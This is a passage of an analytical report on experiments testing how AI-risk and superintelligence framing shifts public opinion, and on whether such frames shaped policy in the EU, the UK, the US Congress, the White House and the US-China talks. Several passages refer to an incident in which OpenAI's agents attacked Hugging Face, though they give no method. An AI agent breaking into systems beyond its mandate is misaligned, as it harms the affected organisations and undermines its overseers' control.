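| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

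The p-values look high for some of the larger differences because Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four would have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which did not reappear in the larger Study 3. People in every group in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

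This is good evidence that extinction headlines don't make readers dismiss present harms. But the critics mainly worry about limited attention. A reader can rate both dangers 8 out of 10, while a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for biased hiring software. James O'Sullivan's complaint was about officials and journalists, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not test. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the article's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

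### Human-like words and a frightening packet

After the attack on Hugging Face, some commentators complained that talk of a rogue AI deflects blame from the company that built it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it. The final sample was 815 Americans without a background in computer science.

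Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about large language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Each explanation came in two versions. For example, one version of the language model text states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other has "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it.

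Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, including responsibility and loss of control, the data fit "no effect" better than a meaningful effect. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI will become as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

So the human-like wording apparently did little to shift blame away from companies. But one of the scenarios about responsibility involved a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and people may judge a break-in differently. In a separate German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording increased trust in AI, so wording may affect some opinions but not others.

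Another 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet, with articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, about 147,000 and 37, are very strong evidence that these answers changed, but they don't measure how much. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

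The result for safety testing is weaker than it looks, because Hou and colleagues compared the same people's answers before and after reading but asked different questions about testing the second time. If the second set asked about things that are harder to test for, confidence would have fallen whatever the participants had read. The people who read the neutral packets answered the same two sets of questions, so comparing their change with that of the Doomsday group would separate the effect of the reading from that of the new questions. The result for AI's overall effect on society is more trustworthy because the same question was used both times, though some participants may have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

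### From worry to policy

Neither article shows much about policy preferences. Hou and colleagues did not measure support for laws. Hoes and Gilardi included petitions and support for AI policies among their 19 outcomes, but their article focuses on what people believe.

Another experiment, from May 2024, measured both beliefs and policy preferences in about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article about AI's benefits, some read one about its risks, and the rest read only a short definition of AI. The article on risks covered topics such as surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. People who read it rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read only the definition. They rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important. The article on benefits made people 0.40 points more hopeful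 but did not reduce their support for regulation.

Beliefs therefore moved about four times as far as support for regulation, perhaps partly because people who already considered regulation very important had little room to move up the scale. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not screen the control group this way because it had no article to read, so the remaining readers may have been more careful than the people in the control group.

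Other experiments on policy have had mixed results. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment, and the positive information reduced support for regulation. An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing an extinction frame. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among participants who read a sentence ending with the warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 59 per cent among those who read that AI could improve lives, and 58 per cent among those who read neither. Showing images of menacing film robots beside the text made no difference.

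Support for a pause seems similarly stable. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 69.1 per cent supported a pause when the question presented the arguments in favour, and 65.9 per cent when it presented the critics' view. By contrast, support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. The surveys differ, but they suggest that the alternatives offered can affect support much more than the arguments presented.

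### What changes when the policy changes

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) varied the policy itself. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal, even though people judge the proposal as a whole.

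People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it could have been due to chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which matters to campaigners who want a worldwide ban.

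None of this tests a frame or a definition of superintelligence. All participants read the same balanced account of benefits and risks before they chose. The features also did not include a ban.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI riskier had a stronger preference for safety. This does not show that frightening people about AI would make them demand more safety, because the study did not randomly assign how worried participants were. The worried participants may have differed from the others in many ways, for example by being more cautious about everything. The May 2024 experiment is better evidence on this point because it randomly assigned who read the frightening article, and it found a small effect on support for regulation.

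### Finding a message that makes people act

Campaigners want people to sign petitions and call their representatives, which requires more than agreement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would be most likely to make them act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

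Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms if they want the public to demand rules for AI.

A ranking cannot show whether any of the 18 messages make people more likely to sign a petition, because one would come first even if none had any effect. Testing that would require a control group and a real petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," greatly lowered the average for mental health.

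The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines change beliefs, because a person can come to think a catastrophe is more plausible and still feel more strongly about her daughter's job.

Trippenbach and colleagues did their survey in October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed how such warnings sound. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups and dial tests run by the research firm Engagious. In dial tests, people continuously record their reactions to a script. The researchers had planned to start with people's current concerns and lead up to catastrophic risks, but found that they needed an example of actual harm to make those risks plausible. They used the attack as that example in the second round.

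Participants in that round also brought up films such as *The Terminator*. The attack story may have reminded them of science fiction, but the new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Since Engagious changed both at once and did not assign people to the two scripts at random, its work is useful for finding ideas to test but can't show how much the attack story persuaded anyone.

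### The race with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by the research organisation GovAI, describes an experiment that tested arguments about an arms race with China. GovAI gave Americans one of three short news items or none. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

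Only the item with Musk had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 per cent. Surprisingly, Hawking's similar warning had little effect. Musk may have been more persuasive, or his message simpler, but the difference could also be due to chance. Three items and two policy questions gave six comparisons. Even if no item had an effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison passed the 5 per cent significance threshold.

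Everyone in GovAI's experiment, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an extra argument on people who already had the race in mind, so the failure of the argument for staying ahead doesn't show that talk of a race is harmless.

On average, people also weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race. A message that makes people more worried about China could therefore increase support for military spending without reducing support for a treaty.

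### One reading in a long debate

Hou and colleagues measured reactions in the same session as the reading, and Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up survey. A shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale might disappear within days, or it might grow if people read similar headlines every day for a year. Hou and colleagues say of their own null result that a difference too small to detect in 815 people could matter across a whole population.

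But the effects of repeated exposure don't simply add up. If 100 headlines each raised a rating by 0.25 points, the total would be 25 points on a scale that goes up to 5. People who have heard a warning many times may hardly react to hearing it again, including people in a control group who read about extinction long before the experiment. The Pew Research Center found almost the same share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and in 2026, despite three years of warnings and promises. Either these had little lasting effect on general concern, or they roughly cancelled out.

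In public debate, someone usually replies to a frightening article. Researchers can imitate this by showing one group both sides, as Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) did with tweets about AI image generators in *Artists or art thieves?*. A test for superintelligence could pair a warning about loss of control with the argument that a ban would delay cures. If support for a ban rose after the warning alone but not after both, a campaign's success would depend on how often its opponents got to answer. The test would still differ from public debate because participants read what the researcher gives them, whereas newspaper readers can skip an article.

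Publication bias is another problem. Suppose 20 teams test a frame that has no effect. On average, one of them will find a significant effect by chance, and if only that team publishes, readers will think the frame works. Reassuringly, Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues, both published studies whose main answer was "probably not". Registering hypotheses in advance also helps, because others can check whether any results are missing. Companies and campaign groups can test messages privately and release only the results that suit them, so their published tests deserve more caution.

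### An experiment on the word itself

None of the experiments above varied the word "superintelligence" or its definition. The closest is an earlier test, in GovAI's *Appendix C*, that randomly assigned people to see the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". They then said which of ten applications used that technology. This shows whether people understand the terms differently, but not whether they would regulate the same technology differently under another name.

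Researchers often have a good reason to keep the definition the same. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people about what they thought AI was. The institute wanted one clear definition for its later experiments, so that differences in people's answers would come from the frames it was testing. To learn how a definition affects people's answers, researchers would have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

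A simple experiment would need four groups. Two would be asked about banning "superintelligence" and two about banning "advanced AI". For each term, one group would get no explanation and the other would read a description used for both terms, such as "a system that greatly outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The proposed law and the alternative to it would otherwise be the same for everyone.

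Suppose 70 per cent of people want to ban "superintelligence" and 60 per cent want to ban "advanced AI" when neither term is described. If both figures move to 65 per cent once people have read the same description, the terms had probably made them picture different systems. If the ten-point gap remains, people are reacting to the name even when they know it refers to the same thing. That would be an equivalence framing effect, like the one with the disease that threatens 600 people.

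To have an 80 per cent chance of telling these two results apart, researchers would need about 3,100 participants, roughly as many as in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. If the gap without a description were only five points, they would need about four times as many.

More groups could read other definitions. One definition might add that people could not control the system, and another might replace "the best human experts" with "the average adult". Participants should also rate how dangerous they think the system is and say when they expect it to exist. A harm condition would probably raise the danger rating, but it might also make people think that nobody will build such a system, so support for a ban could stay the same. Researchers should contact participants again a month later to see whether they still support the ban.

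## What the policy record shows

Politicians have often repeated what campaigners and companies say about superintelligence, but it is hard to show that these words changed their decisions. A link between a text and a later decision is documented if the decision-makers quote the text or cite it as a reason. The link is plausible if the timing and the contacts between the people involved fit. If only the timing fits, the text and the decision are merely simultaneous. Even a documented link can be superficial, since a minister can quote a new warning in support of a policy she chose years ago.

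| Case | Problem named | Remedies considered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK, 2023 | Extinction and other catastrophes | A summit, an expert panel, tests of new models | A pause in training |
| Renaming of the UK's institute, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Security research and testing | Work on bias and free speech |
| Sanders's draft bill, March 2026 | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, energy use, extinction | A halt to data centres, federal approval of AI products | A ban on superintelligence |
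| White House accord, September 2026 | Unsafe models, with China as the rival | Voluntary controls and audits | Binding rules, a slower pace |
| US–China talks, September 2026 | AI risks and incidents | Regular talks, an incident channel | Agreed limits on development |

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley Park

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite her speech in a review of academic writing on existential risk. The Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, so the warning can't explain why the EU decided to regulate AI. Von der Leyen called for an international panel of experts like the one on climate change. She also offered AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers, so she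 evidently did not conclude that Europe should build less AI.

On 7 June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. This was eight days after the extinction statement and three months before von der Leyen's speech. The statement may have influenced him, but he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and all three later signed it. O'Shaughnessy reports that Sunak spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after a meeting with company heads. They may have persuaded him directly, in which case he would probably have held the summit without the statement.

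Before the Bletchley Park summit, O'Shaughnessy complained that its focus on "safety" left out privacy, human rights and the effects on workers. The declaration that governments signed there that November did mention human rights, bias and privacy, as well as potentially catastrophic harm. But the summit's most lasting result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was set up mainly to test the most capable models. The summit produced no comparable institution for human rights, bias or privacy.

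Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of catastrophe is creating "political lock-in effects". Lock-in means that early decisions make it hard to change course later, as when a city builds its suburbs around roads and then can't easily switch to trains. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, which makes it weak evidence for lock-in, though he signed a milder law on frontier models a year later. The center's role in the drafting is documented, but it doesn't show that most legislators were convinced AI might kill everyone.

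Bareis and colleagues call Donald Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, who has long warned about AI, perhaps the most striking example. They also think Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. However, Andreessen calls holding AI back a form of murder, and Trump has consistently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Ties to a president don't show how they affected his views. The review covers 81 academic papers, so it is much better evidence of how scholars argue than of how governments make decisions.

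### Britain drops the word "safety"

Any lasting effect of the summit should be visible in the AI Safety Institute, which came out of it. The institute survived a change of government in 2024. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

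O'Shaughnessy had feared that the word "safety" would crowd out subjects such as civil rights. The British government dropped both the word and the subject of bias at the same time. The word probably caused neither change, because Kyle announced the new name and the new priorities together. Concern about loss of control continued after the name changed, and later that year the institute launched a fund for alignment research.

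One rival explanation for the new name is American politics. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, but the only link between Vance's speech and the new name is their timing. A government worried about crime and weapons could have chosen the same name anyway.

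### A warning about superintelligence in a data-centre bill

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Five months later, Bernie Sanders quoted it in the findings of a draft U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The quotation is the last of 16 items in the findings, and most of the others have little to do with superintelligence. Six of the first ten concern machines replacing workers, while only one mentions AI wiping people out, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance. Sanders also lists the personal fortunes of five billionaires.

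He proposed to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that would:

- require federal approval of AI products before their release,
- share the economic gains with workers,
- protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage.

Superintelligence does not appear in any of these conditions. The federal reviewers would have to consider "the future of humanity", but they would review a system only before its release, so companies could still use unreleased systems internally without review, as under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A halt to data centres would still slow the companies by limiting their computing power. Sanders would also have banned exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably have meant almost every country.

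The sponsor's earlier views explain this draft better than the statement does. Sanders has campaigned against concentrated wealth for decades, and a moratorium that depends on union jobs and shared gains from AI fits that campaign closely. The institute's warning gave him another argument for it.

The bill that Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 is more likely to reflect the statement's influence, because it would ban superintelligence itself. The March draft shows that Sanders's office knew about the statement at least five months before he announced the ban. In between, however, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and his office cited the attack in support of the bill. The statement and the attack are therefore both plausible influences on the ban. If Sanders modeled the ban on the statement, he kept the prohibition but left out the institute's provision for lifting it.

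### The race with China and the White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Self-policing, internal checks*, in the Hindustan Times, describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

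Three days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and he meant to keep it there, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The race was his stated reason for refusing to slow down, but it doesn't make that refusal necessary. Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right and China keeps its present pace, the United States could pause for six months and still be ahead. Someone who wanted a slower pace could therefore cite the same lead to argue that slowing down would be safe.

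The race with China is a plausible but unproven reason for the accord being voluntary. Congress could make audits compulsory without slowing development much. The Biden administration also chose voluntary commitments in 2023, when, as O'Shaughnessy notes, Biden was recounting a meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Two presidents who framed AI very differently began with the same remedy, though Biden soon added an executive order with binding duties for the largest models. Voluntary commitments are quick to arrange and need no votes in Congress, so they appeal to presidents regardless of their views on China.

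Recent incidents explain some of the accord's content better than the race does. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier very likely influenced this line.

The companies probably influenced the accord as well. Dario Amodei had publicly proposed outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and Sam Altman had publicly agreed to admit them. The accord provides for auditors or evaluators, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. It also omits Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of development, which would have constrained the companies most. The signatories postponed binding rules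 without ruling them out, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton is a natural choice both for someone who sees AI as a contest with China, because he is an intelligence chief, and for someone who mainly wants companies to have proper auditors, because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission.

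### Two names for one dialogue

In May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump's announcement of the name "Super Intelligence" to the UN and Amodei's appeal for agreements with authoritarian states both came in September, so neither can have caused the decision to talk.

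After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
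| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not adopt the term. In a statement quoted by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said that it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested that all parties discuss the matter further.

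The difference is harmless for now because both names cover the same technology. It would matter if Washington narrowed its definition to frontier systems. If an older program at a Chinese bank then malfunctioned and disrupted payments in New York, Beijing would have an AI incident to report, but an American official could argue that it was not an SI incident and did not belong on the channel. Under the scholarly definition of superintelligence, there would be no incidents to report.

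The two governments have also had different purposes. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an earlier round of talks that China treated largely as a way to stabilise relations, as it had treated climate talks. The White House National Security Council helped lead the American side. In September, Xi said that AI must stay "under human control". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Under these frames the two countries could agree to exchange views and report incidents, but neither leader proposed a joint limit on what companies may build.

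Incidents are again a serious rival explanation for the talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, gives their growing number as a reason why two years without official talks was too long. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Trump said the United States was ahead, and the meeting is compatible with either claim.

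### Congress after the elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with the record of the Republican majority, which mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. The day after the vote, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that the agenda for the first day should include a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Casar replied "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

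The ban is still a long way from becoming law. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions of the Sanders and Casar bill are both in committee. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump is also unlikely to sign a ban on something called superintelligence, because he recently wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", his name for AI in general. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

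Other proposals have better prospects. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings first and considers bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, most likely to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Senior House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, so under this rule Congress could have waited ten days to hear of it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will produce light-touch rules.

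The election is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the pollsters asked about the two subjects together, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and one who feared extinction would have given the same answer. Voters also approved local measures to restrict data centres, more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's count and about 33 of the 45 on the ballot by Landes's. Landes writes that the main worries behind these votes were bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

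Before the election, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described existential warnings as unlikely to move Congress, and a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the only plausible action. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and what data centres add to household bills, which both parties can support without agreeing on what a superintelligence is.

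### Do frames steer policies or serve them?

One reading of this record is that frames shape policy. Von der Leyen used a non-profit's sentence about extinction in one of her most important speeches of the year, and Sanders put a campaign's demand into a draft bill and proposed a ban within six months. A permanent ban on a kind of AI had no prominent sponsor in American politics before September 2026. After three years of campaigning, two bills propose one, and it has supporters in the incoming majority.

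On the other reading, politicians choose frames that suit policies they already want. Von der Leyen's AI Act was two years old when she quoted the warning, and Sanders had opposed concentrated wealth long before he mentioned superintelligence. Trump wanted to press ahead and used the race with China to justify it. He could even describe a lead over China as a reason to hurry, though it might have allowed him to slow down.

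The second reading fits more of the five cases, because most of the politicians took positions roughly in line with their earlier views. The clearest evidence for the first would be a politician who accepted a frame and then made a sacrifice to do something he had previously opposed, but none of the five cases includes one. Trump came closest when he put his name to an accord on safety audits, but he gave up very little because the accord binds nobody.

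The cases also overstate the power of frames, because each was chosen for having both a prominent frame and a decision that might have followed from it. Frames that led to no decision are easier to overlook. In March 2023, for example, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The companies continued training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

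Both readings can be partly right if frames matter mainly at certain moments. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that advocates keep solutions ready until a crisis or an election gives them an opening. A ban on superintelligence fits this description. Campaigners had been asking for one since 2025, so Sanders and Casar had a proposal available when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They might have waited if the attack hadn't happened, or asked only for better security if there had been no campaign for a ban.

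Dated drafts and meeting records would help decide between these explanations. If Sanders's staff had been working on a ban before October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's statement probably gave them little more than a useful quotation. If the first draft dates from the following winter, the statement is a more likely explanation. If they had written nothing before July 2026, the attack is the more likely one.
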